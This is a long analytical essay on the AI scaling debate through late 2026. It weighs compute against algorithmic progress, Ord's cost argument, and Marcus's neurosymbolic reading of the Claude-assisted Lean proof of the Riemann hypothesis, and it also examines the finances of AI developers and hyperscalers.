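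They found most of the unexplained gain when they compared transformers with LSTMs, the earlier type of language network, at increasing scales. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. When they extrapolated it to the largest training runs of 2023, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. Someone training small models over those years would have seen much slower progress.

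This makes it harder to credit the progress to either compute or methods alone. Extra compute would have produced much less progress without transformers, which would themselves have been only a modest improvement without the extra compute. The 44% calculated above is a convenient way to divide growth rates, but it doesn't mean that 44% of the progress would have happened without new methods.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) considers how far this distorts the companies' own estimates. He imagines a company that trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the company calculates an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. But some of that gain appears only at the larger scale. With just 10^25 operations,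 the 2026 methods might match what the 2025 methods could do with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5 times.

Davidson made up these numbers to illustrate why he expects the bias to be small. He thinks companies probably compare methods every few months, so compute has little time to grow between measurements, whereas Gundlach and colleagues covered eleven years in which it grew enormously. Anthropic's ceiling gives him some support, because if Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 2 × 10^25 operations, as a cost of $30 million would imply, later models below 10^26 used at most five times as much.

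Some large gains have also come without any increase in scale. In a public contest that began in 2024, programmers compete to train a small model like GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. The record fell from 45 minutes to under three minutes by late 2025. Some of the improvement came from code that uses the chips better, which saves time and money without reducing the number of operations. The contest doesn't show whether the same methods would help a frontier model.

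### The frontier gets dearer as old abilities get cheaper

Critics of scaling often point to the rising cost of each advance at the frontier, while supporters often point to the falling price of existing abilities.

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how much progress costs. The company spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and that spending has grown about fourfold a year, which implies about $1.7 billion in 2024. During 2024, its best ECI score rose from 119 to 134. Its best score was about 150 by the end of 2025, and Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026.

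| Period | Compute bill | Rise in Anthropic's best ECI score | Compute bill per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $1.7 billion | 15 points | about $115 million |
| January to September 2026 | about $18.9 billion | 24 points by November | about $790 million |

On these figures, the cost of each point rose about sevenfold in two years. The true rise was probably steeper, because the 2026 row includes gains up to November but spending only up to September. However, part of the spending in each period went to serving customers. And if later points are harder or more valuable, the comparison overstates the decline in what the money buys.

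Customers also pay more for the newest models. Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens in mid-2026, twice as much as its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks, was only 5.7% higher. But even a model that scores slightly higher on such an index may complete a valuable task that its predecessor failed.

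The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 142 on the ECI and cost $60 per million output tokens. Eight months later, GPT-5 mini scored 144 and cost $2, one-thirtieth as much. In a 2025 study of several benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. The cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability also falls. In early 2025, Amodei estimated the drop at about fourfold a year, slower than the sixfold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues later found.

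The same growth rates make frontier models more expensive to train and existing abilities cheaper to reproduce. Suppose it costs $100 million to train a frontier model this year. If efficiency improves sixfold, an equally good model will cost about $17 million next year. If a company instead uses four times as much compute to stay at the frontier, and the price per operation doesn't change, it will pay $400 million for a better model. Critics can accurately point to the fourfold increase at the frontier, and supporters to the lower cost of matching the earlier model.

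Token prices can mislead in either direction, because models differ in how many tokens they use. Sonnet 5 had the same regular token prices as Sonnet 4.6, but The Decoder reports that its cost per task in Artificial Analysis's tests nearly doubled, from about $1.20 to $2.29. On some benchmarks, it went through about three times as many rounds of work. It also cost more per task than the larger Opus 4.8 ($1.97), although it did better on some of the tasks. SemiAnalysis, which analyses the chip and AI industries, argues for the same reason that cost per task is the right measure. In its example, Mythos cost about five times as much per token as Opus, but it solved the same problems with fewer tokens, which offset much of the difference.

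### Ord's argument

Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who questioned OpenAI's loss curve, has made the most detailed case that scaling delivers too little for its cost. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he argues that the scaling laws describe returns that are predictable but remarkably poor. A millionfold increase in compute only halves the loss, although the laws look impressive as a straight line on logarithmic charts.

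Later in 2025, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he applied the same test to reinforcement learning. He estimated from OpenAI's published charts that raising a model's scores as much as letting it reason ten times as long does would take a hundred times as much reinforcement learning. Matching the gain from reasoning a hundred times as long would take ten thousand times as much.

Ord thought these poor returns had not mattered much at first, because reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of the cost of training. Suppose a company spends $100 million on pretraining and $1 million on reinforcement learning. Spending ten times as much on reinforcement learning raises the total only from $101 million to $110 million. Another tenfold increase brings it to $200 million, and one more to $1.1 billion. He estimated that by late 2025 companies had scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold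 and passed the stage when such increases added little to the total. Further gains would have to come largely from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every answer.

He later asked whether the cost of AI agents was rising along with the length of the tasks they could do. METR's time horizons don't include cost, and an agent that can complete a ten-hour job is much less useful if it costs more than the person it replaces. The doubling in Sonnet 5's cost per task shows that his concern is reasonable, although SemiAnalysis's comparison shows that more capable models don't always cost more to use.

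The main objection to his argument is that it holds methods fixed. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, it grows a millionfold in a little over four years. Better methods account for a factor of about 2,400, so the developer needs only about 415 times as much actual compute. This makes a millionfold increase far less absurd than it sounds. At constant prices, though, a $140 million training run would still become a $58 billion one, so companies would also need cheaper chips or even faster progress in methods.

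Falling prices also weaken Ord's point about inference. If the price of a given ability falls tenfold a year, an answer that costs $100 in computation today may cost $10 next year. Ord can reply that users will then want something harder and pay $100 again. But that may be worth paying if, for example, the answer saves $1,000 of an engineer's time, so his figures alone can't show that the spending is wasteful.

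Capabilities have also kept rising since he argued that the cheap gains were nearly over. The best ECI score rose by about 20 points in the year to November 2026. In the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate of progress at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. On this account, Anthropic's recent acceleration is a one-time change that OpenAI had already been through, and each company has improved at a fairly steady rate since its own change.

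A steady rate of progress is better than Ord's argument implies, but it doesn't refute him. OpenAI's pretraining began improving again in 2026 and may have made up for slower gains from reinforcement learning, while Anthropic's compute bill kept growing about fourfold a year. Ord's claim was also about the cost of progress, and the rising cost of each new ECI point is consistent with that.

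## Whether the recent successes belong to scaled networks or to hybrid systems

Developers now connect language models to programs, search tools and proof checkers, and Marcus claims the resulting improvements for his side. In his view, a model that uses these tools is a neurosymbolic system, so its successes show that he was right to recommend symbols. Critics answer that he has renamed ordinary tool use. The most important case for both sides came in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

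### What Marcus counts as neurosymbolic

In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (July 2024), Marcus called two DeepMind systems neurosymbolic. AlphaProof paired a language model with the proof checker Lean, and AlphaGeometry paired one with a program that derives geometrical facts by rule. These are clear cases, because neither system could have produced its proofs without its symbolic component. A year later, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he extended the claim to general-purpose models that write and run short programs. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, by Belle and Marcus, describes neurosymbolic AI as a "broad church".

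Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics, and the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen dispute the neurosymbolic reading. They object that a network that calls a program is still the same network, just as an accountant who picks up a calculator doesn't acquire a new kind of mind. The network had to learn from training which program to write and what to do with the answer. Marcus can reply that under the pure scaling thesis, the network alone would reach general intelligence, so if it needs programs to get there, the thesis was wrong.

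Whether a success belongs to the network or to a hybrid system depends largely on when the symbolic program is used. A proof checker can score a model's attempts during training, and the finished network then works without it. The checker can also point out errors while the model is working, so that the model can fix them. Or it can check the finished answer, so people know whether to believe the result, but this adds nothing to the model's ability.

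### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026) gives a simple version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The number of primes up to *n* can be estimated by treating each whole number *x* as having a probability of 1/ln *x* of being prime. If the hypothesis is true, this estimate never differs from the actual number by much more than √*n*. Up to one million, the estimate is about 78,627 and the actual number is 78,498, a difference of 129, while √*n* is 1,000.

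Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had been doing mathematics with Claude for months. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a timeline from Alpöge's announcement, in which the steps that led to this proof took about six weeks, from an OpenAI result on October 6 to November 16. Alpöge chose the direction. He was working with two ideas that combined well in a simplified problem, and looked for a place in number theory where they might do the same.

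The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov counted points by building a function that vanishes many times at each one. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, so if it vanishes ten times at every point, there can be at most ten points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times. Claude proposed imitating it with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, it suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, or a thousand when *X* is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and he has said he has little mastery of some of the theory involved.

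So a person supplied the direction and the model supplied at least one of the decisive ideas. Neither contribution came from a symbolic program.

### What Lean and its library did

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean states every definition and inference explicitly, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. Lean's main library, Mathlib, holds more than two million lines of mathematics that hundreds of people formalised over several years. A new proof can cite a theorem from Mathlib without proving it again.

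Alpöge released no paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Volunteers had compiled the code and put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file. They used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement, then ran the proof through several kernels written in different programming languages. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Aaronson notes that past bugs in Lean's kernel allowed proofs that 0 = 1, but two of the checkers the volunteers used have been proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

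This checking didn't help find the argument, but Lean probably mattered earlier too. Suppose a model writes a million-step proof and gets each step right 99.999% of the time. It will make ten mistakes on average, and the chance of making none is about 1 in 22,000. With a checker, the model can find the bad steps and retry them. This is the best reason for calling the project a hybrid, and it fits what Marcus has always said about the reliability of networks, although a human mathematician would also make mistakes in a million steps.

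Marcus is only partly right that the project leaned heavily on Mathlib. The proof builds on Mathlib, but Claude also wrote much of its own library. The final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original code, according to the Chinese news report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026). The rest builds the tools the argument needs, many of them well-established theories that Mathlib lacked. Claude had already done this kind of work when Anthropic set it to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026, a task it finished in eleven days. People commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics, and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the theorem. Mathematicians had proved that theorem in the 1990s, so this result shows skill in writing formal proofs more than in discovering them.

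### Marcus's reading of the result

Two days after the announcement, Marcus called the news "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), but argued that many people had misread it. He wrote that Claude had needed extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician, and that success had depended on Lean and Mathlib, which have no equivalent in medicine or business. He compared the result to IBM's Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov in 1997, which he considered an astonishing use of brute force that did not generalise to much else.

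He is probably right about the guidance in this case. Anthropic reported in August that it had asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis and that Claude could not resolve it but did produce a new result about the Riemann zeta function. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, thinks Alpöge has been perhaps better than anyone at getting new theorems out of AI, but can't tell how much of that is skill and how much is access to better models and more compute. Other results needed much less help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between this case and the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

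Alpöge's guidance bears on whether AGI has arrived, and Marcus can fairly say that a general intelligence wouldn't have needed it. But Alpöge is not a symbolic component, so his part in the work doesn't make Claude a hybrid system.

The Deep Blue comparison is weaker. Deep Blue ran on chips built for chess, used chess knowledge that people had written in, and could do nothing else. Claude is a general language model that also writes software and drafts letters. The comparison works better for the method, since training and checking against a verifier that is always right might not carry over to fields without one. Mathematicians have also used Deep Blue's match to make the opposite point. When an AI solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in September, Tristan Buckmaster called it a Deep Blue moment, meaning a sea change, Scientific American reported.

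Marcus also wrote that the proof was 250,000 pages long and "hardly elegant". He took the figure from the announcement by Alpöge, who had made a written version as long as he could for fun and soon afterwards said the figure was a joke. Landymore (2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026) adds that Alpöge padded the pages rather than inventing them, and that he was not withdrawing the proof.

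The figure of 60,000 pages was a poor guide to how much argument the proof needed. On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a new Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length. They also posted a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein ran the shorter one through six kernels, and it passed all of them (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Jay reports that an ordinary computer can build it in an hour or two, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful one.

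Marcus had added that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques or concepts. That was reasonable after two days, but it did not hold up. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to a broader form of the hypothesis, though its result still depends on three published theorems. A method that others can extend so quickly is more than brute force. But the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said in the same week that people didn't yet know why the theorem was true.

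### Mathematics without a proof checker

If Lean were the main reason for AI's success in mathematics, models should do much worse without it. Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, give some evidence on this. In 2024 AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points out of 42, a silver medal. People first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, enough for gold. These models worked within the pupils' time limit and wrote their proofs in plain language, and people marked them.

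The newer models did better without Lean than the earlier hybrids had done with it. Harmonic's Aristotle, which writes its proofs in Lean, solved five of the six problems in 2025, the same number as the two models that worked without it. Systems could therefore solve problems of that difficulty without a proof checker, and using one gave no obvious advantage.

This is the best evidence against Marcus's reading, but the companies didn't fully describe how they trained the models. If a symbolic checker scored some of the attempts during training, Marcus could call the models neurosymbolic, as he did DeepSeek's R1. Olympiad proofs are also only a few pages long, and a model that makes one mistake in a thousand steps can write a good short proof but has almost no chance of writing a correct one with a million steps.

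Another result from the autumn, on a problem called 3-SAT, needed neither a guide nor an enormous proof. A computer gets a list of conditions, such as "*x* is true or *y* is false or *z* is true", and has to decide whether any choice of true and false for the *n* variables satisfies them all. Trying every choice takes 2^*n* steps. Faster methods existed, but most experts believed that the exponent must always grow in proportion to *n*. In October 2026 Anthropic published an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly, and it says an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input. OpenAI published its own refutation of the experts' belief that month, with a Lean proof. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so confidence in the result no longer depends on a machine check.

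Some major results of 2026 therefore did not depend on human guidance, and some could be trusted without being checked in Lean. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 in July to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomials. Anyone can check such a counterexample by doing the algebra.

People can still trust AI output more when it has been formally checked. Aaronson observed in November that people had so far retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate but none that had one. Researchers may be more likely to formalise results they already believe, which would exaggerate the difference, but its direction is what Marcus would expect.

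### Coding agents

Marcus also counts coding agents, which run a language model inside a conventional program, as hybrids. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run the tests. The program carries it out and returns the output, including any error messages, which the model uses to write the next command. This loop may repeat hundreds of times before the model signals that the job is finished.

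Coding agents use a good deal of symbolic machinery. The compiler, the tests and the program that runs the agent's loop all follow explicit rules, and a model that could only write its best guess would be much less useful to a programmer. But programmers had compilers, tests and command lines for decades before agents existed. The new part was a network that could use them, so supporters of scaling can fairly ask why the old part should get the credit.

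### The same model with and without tools

Experiments can divide the credit better than definitions can. A researcher could test a strong model and a weak one, each with and without the tools. If the strong model without tools beats the weak one with them, the network matters more on that test, and if it loses, the tools matter more. If both models fail without tools but the strong one succeeds with them, it makes little sense to credit the network or the tools alone.

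Companies have published parts of this comparison. The figures for o3 and o4-mini come from OpenAI's April 2025 announcement, and those for Grok 4 come from xAI's July 2025 announcement. The last row comes from *SWE-agent* (2024), by John Yang and colleagues, which compared a model that was given some relevant files and wrote a fix in a single attempt with the same model working as an agent.

| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools |
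|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (a US mathematics contest) | o4-mini | 92.7% | 99.5% |
| AIME 2025 | o3 | 88.9% | 98.4% |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | o4-mini | 14.3% | 17.7% |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | o3 | 20.3% | 24.9% |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% |
| SWE-bench (repairing software) | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.3% | 12.5% |

Tools improved the results in every case. Running Python cut o3's error rate on the mathematics contest from 11.1% to 1.6%, and working as an agent made GPT-4 Turbo nearly ten times as likely to repair a program. Marcus is right that crediting these scores to the network alone leaves out part of the explanation. The gains on *Humanity's Last Exam* are harder to interpret because the tools there included web search, and looking up a fact is different from applying a rule.

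On *Humanity's Last Exam*, however, o3 without tools did better than o4-mini with them. The difference between models is much larger in programming. The researchers who maintain SWE-bench have tested many models with the same deliberately simple agent, which gives them little more than a command line. On 500 selected tasks, GPT-4o from 2024 solved 21.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 from late 2025 solved 74.4%. The newer model may have seen some of the problems in training, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

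Results in Lean are similar. In 2024 George Tsoukalas and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write Lean proofs for 640 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, and it proved one. A year later Hilbert, a system from Apple built around Gemini 2.5 Pro, proved 462 out of 660. Hilbert also had far more elaborate software and many more attempts, so the model doesn't explain all of the improvement. But GPT-4 had Lean and Mathlib too, and they helped it almost not at all.

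These results suggest that tools explain much of what a system can do at a given time, while most of the improvement from year to year comes from better networks. The command line, Python and Lean changed much less between 2024 and 2026 than the models did. Marcus could still answer that the networks improved partly because developers trained them against compilers and proof checkers. Testing that would require training two copies of a model with equal compute, one without rewards from symbolic checkers, which would be expensive.

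The test for the Riemann proof would be to give an older model Lean, the same library and the same help from Alpöge, and it would very probably fail. Today's Claude would very probably also fail to write 17 million correct lines without Lean, though it might manage a version as short as the one Sernau's team produced. Supporters of scaling and supporters of hybrid systems can therefore each call their own contribution indispensable.

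### Where no program can check the answer

Marcus wrote that he had predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a similar limit. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to anything "you can definitely test". But Yudkowsky counts AI research itself as testable, so he is alarmed by methods that Marcus considers narrow.

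A perfect checker is more useful when each check is quick. If testing an attempt at a program takes five minutes, a thousand machines can test ten thousand attempts in under an hour. A drug trial takes years, and nobody can run ten thousand of them to train a model. A contract may never get a clear verdict, since two good lawyers can disagree about whether it is well drafted, and the clause that matters may not come up for a decade. Marcus's point about Mathlib is also stronger in such fields. Claude could write its own library of mathematics because Lean rejected the mistakes, but someone would have to find out whether the entries in a library of medical facts were true.

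The Olympiad is again the best evidence that training can work without automatic checks. Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's model, said at the time that long proofs in plain language are hard to verify and that the team had gone beyond rewards that depend on a clear right answer. If the same approach works for legal drafting or planning experiments, verification will matter less than Marcus thinks. But among answers that are hard to check, proofs are an easy case, because qualified markers nearly always agree about them in the end.

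Mathematics also includes work that no program can grade. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can understand and share, whereas Lean checks only whether the steps follow. Models have done less well at making proofs understandable. McBurnett reports that the mathematician Terence Tao called AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed", because it dwells on trivial points and hurries past the interesting ones. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide, a working draft from two days after the announcement, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not fully prove any of them. A 45-page outline of the shorter proof has followed. If models learn to explain the proof as well as they can check it, they will have improved at a task that Lean cannot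 score.

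## Whether revenue can repay the investment

AI can repay investors for the data centres only if it does work that customers will buy for more than it costs to supply, and proving a famous theorem brings in almost no money. Marcus has argued since 2023 that AI probably won't repay them. For most of that time, outsiders had few figures to check his claim against. By late 2026, Anthropic had published its accounts, reporters had obtained OpenAI's, and the hyperscalers, which build and rent out very large computing capacity, had said what they would spend that year.

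### Marcus's economic argument

In an August 2023 post, "What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?", Marcus wrote that investors were valuing AI companies as if they would serve trillion-dollar markets, although their revenue was rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions of dollars. He accepted that revenue might grow a thousandfold but thought this speculative, mainly because he saw no way to fix hallucinations.

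In his next post he predicted price wars, and he repeated the prediction in September 2026 on a podcast with the investor Jim Chanos. According to *“AI空头”思考* (龙, 2026), a Chinese report of the conversation, he said that no company now keeps a lead for more than two weeks and that token prices had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude in two or three years.

Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion developing equally good models, and each spends $1 on computing to do a certain task. If one charges $3, the other can take its customers by charging $2.50. They can keep undercutting each other until the price is barely above $1. At that price, both cover the cost of serving customers, but neither gets its $10 billion back.

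Marcus also thinks that unreliability limits what customers gain. Suppose a model saves an employee an hour, worth $50, but checking its work takes 20 minutes, worth about $17. If one answer in ten still contains a mistake after checking, and each mistake costs $200 to fix, mistakes cost another $20 per answer on average. The customer gains about $13 and won't pay more than that. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 5% would nearly double the gain, to about $23, so Marcus's point depends on how fast reliability improves.

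In June 2026 Marcus told Financial Times readers that he expected AI companies to share the airlines' problems of small margins, intense competition, high expenses and dependence on outside suppliers for equipment (Ma, 2026, *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*). He added that most chips lose value as better ones come out, and that more efficient models might need fewer of them.

Cheap flights have greatly benefited passengers but often earned airline shareholders little, and AI could easily turn out the same way. AI companies may be worse off than airlines in one respect, because an aircraft can fly for 25 years. But they also have an advantage over airlines, because their product keeps changing. Anthropic charged twice as much for Claude Fable 5 as for its predecessor, whereas an airline can't double its fares by offering flights that take a tenth of the time.

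By November Marcus was also warning that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, was financing some of its own customers. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, he wrote that several of these companies would be in trouble if Nvidia stopped acting as "everybody's banker". He also admitted that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected". He wrote that he had always thought the economics made no sense, but couldn't say when investors would notice.

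### The reply

Supporters of the spending agree that prices are falling but say costs are falling too. Meta told investors in October that its AI agent, Muse, takes a great deal of computing to run, but that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, Fitzgerald reports. A company that cuts its price by 80% and its costs by 90% raises its profit margin. But competition can erase this gain if rivals cut their costs as quickly.

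They also point to revenue. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Few companies have ever grown so fast. That growth is relevant to Marcus's two main objections, price wars and unreliability, because both concern how much customers will pay.

The cloud companies say they could sell more computing capacity if they had it. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew 48% at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, and more than doubled at Google's cloud business, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

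Demand that exceeds supply is good evidence that people want the product at its current price, but weaker evidence that the price covers the full cost. A restaurant that charged $10 for meals that cost $20 to make would also have a queue. Some of the cloud companies' best customers are AI developers spending their investors' money, and they can keep buying only while those investors are willing to fund them.

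Optimists compare data centres with railways, which stayed useful after many of the companies that built them had failed. Buildings and power connections may well last that long, but the chips, which account for most of the cost, won't. Reuse also does little for the original investors. If a data centre that cost $10 billion is sold for $3 billion, the new owner may do very well and the public may get cheap computing, but the builder loses $7 billion.

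### What the hyperscalers are spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, by Fitzgerald's count. In January they forecast a little over $640 billion. Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

The four companies have drawn most of the money from their older businesses, such as search advertising, online shopping and office software. Their combined free cash flow, which is the cash left from operations after paying for long-lived assets, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Google had also promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies in future years. Companies that want to spend more in 2027 will therefore have to borrow more, unless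 their income rises quickly.

Chanos, who makes money when share prices fall, looks at how much extra profit the hyperscalers earn on the extra capital they invest. If a company invests another $100 billion and its yearly profit rises by $12 billion, the return is 12%. He says this return peaked in 2024 and has fallen fast since. If the decline continues, by mid-2027 even the best-placed hyperscaler's return will be below its cost of capital, so new investment would destroy value.

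A company looks worse on this measure during a building boom, because a half-built data centre counts as capital but earns nothing. Returns would fall for a while even if every project eventually paid off. Chanos would have a much stronger case if they were still falling a year or two after building slowed.

### A break-even example

Suppose companies spend $700 billion on data centres in one year, 60% of it on chips and 40% on buildings and their fittings. If the chips last five years and the buildings twenty, the yearly cost is:

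$420 billion ÷ 5 + $280 billion ÷ 20 = $84 billion + $14 billion = $98 billion

If the chips last only three years, the cost is $154 billion. The last column of the table shows how much the owners would have to earn each year, before running costs, to get their money back with an 8% annual return.

| Useful life of chips | Yearly cost | Yearly cost with an 8% return |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $84 billion | about $119 billion |
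| 5 years | $98 billion | about $134 billion |
| 3 years | $154 billion | about $191 billion |

Google assumes in its accounts that servers and networking equipment generally last six years. If the right figure turned out to be three, a company using six would be greatly understating its costs and so overstating its profits. A chip's useful life ends when renting it out no longer covers the cost of its electricity and space, even if it still works. A shortage of computing keeps old chips in use for longer, so a fall in demand would hurt the builders both by lowering rents and by shortening the useful lives of their chips.

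The example covers one year of construction, but the companies build every year. If they spent $700 billion annually, the yearly charge would reach $490 billion by the fifth year. The charge that year would be the same if chips lasted three years instead of five, because the companies would already have fully written off the oldest ones. But they would be earning money from only three years' worth of chips instead of five.

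These figures leave out electricity, staff, repairs, taxes and the cost of developing models. They also do not account for the months before a new data centre opens or any money from selling old equipment. But some of the benefit never appears as AI revenue. If better models help Meta choose advertisements, for example, the gain appears in its advertising sales.

At the third quarter's rate of nearly $10 billion, Anthropic's compute bill comes to about $39 billion a year. Even if all of that went to the owners of new data centres, it would cover only 40% of the $98 billion, and much of it has to pay for electricity and other running costs. Spending by one of the two largest AI developers therefore falls far short of supporting a single year's building, so the hyperscalers need many other customers or equally valuable uses of their own.

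### OpenAI's revenue and losses

OpenAI fits Marcus's description well. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.9 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft.

OpenAI's revenue then grew quickly until the autumn. It rose 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The operating loss for the third quarter was $13.5 billion. The Next Web put that quarter's revenue at $10 billion, so OpenAI was spending about $2.35 for each dollar it took in, only a little less than the $2.60 it spent in 2025.

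At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue (a month's sales projected over a year) was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that insiders blamed the disappointing reception of GPT-6.2. Two months is a short time, and OpenAI says that its advertising business is growing fast. But the pause is what Marcus would expect if customers can easily switch to other providers.

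Marcus has compared OpenAI with WeWork, an office-rental company that investors valued at tens of billions of dollars until it tried to sell shares to the public in 2019 and had to publish its accounts. In *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?*, Marcus (2026) suggested that doubts about OpenAI's valuation may have been part of the reason it put off its own public share sale until 2027.

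### Anthropic's prospectus and share sale

Anthropic is a harder case for Marcus. Its October 2026 prospectus showed a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. But $72.4 billion of this came from convertible notes, loans that lenders can exchange for shares. Investors had become more optimistic about Anthropic, which raised the value of the shares it owed these lenders. Accounting rules count that increase as a loss, although no cash left the company.

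The operating loss, which leaves this out, was $693 million, compared with $2.1 billion a year earlier. Anthropic also reports an adjusted profit that excludes share-based pay and certain charitable gifts. On that basis, its margin rose from −13% in the first quarter to 19% in the second, then fell to 11% in the third, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Adjusted profits overstate how well a company is doing because they leave out the shares given to employees, which are a real cost to the other shareholders. Under ordinary accounting, Anthropic still had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.4 billion excluding $21.9 billion of non-cash changes in the value of notes and similar items. But its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the first nine months of the year.

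Marcus wrote in November that Anthropic had never been demonstrably profitable, except in one quarter when it had help from Elon Musk and customers were "tokenmaxxing", or using as much AI as possible with little regard to cost. He is right by ordinary accounting rules. But Anthropic spends most of its compute budget on research and still brings in more cash than it uses, which makes it very different from the airline he describes and even more different from WeWork.

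The third quarter supports him better. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in three months, slow by its standards, and Mowshowitz thinks the company had struggled against OpenAI and others. The research firm Sacra calculates that revenue fell from 2.08 times the compute bill to 1.72 times. Anthropic attributed this mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. So it had to pay high prices to meet demand, which helped its suppliers but hurt its margin. OpenAI gained ground that summer and then stalled in the autumn after a weak release. Both companies' results suggest that a lead brings in a lot of money but doesn't last long.

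Some of Anthropic's revenue also looks insecure. Its five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the company estimates that 5% to 7% came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. Nearly half comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic.

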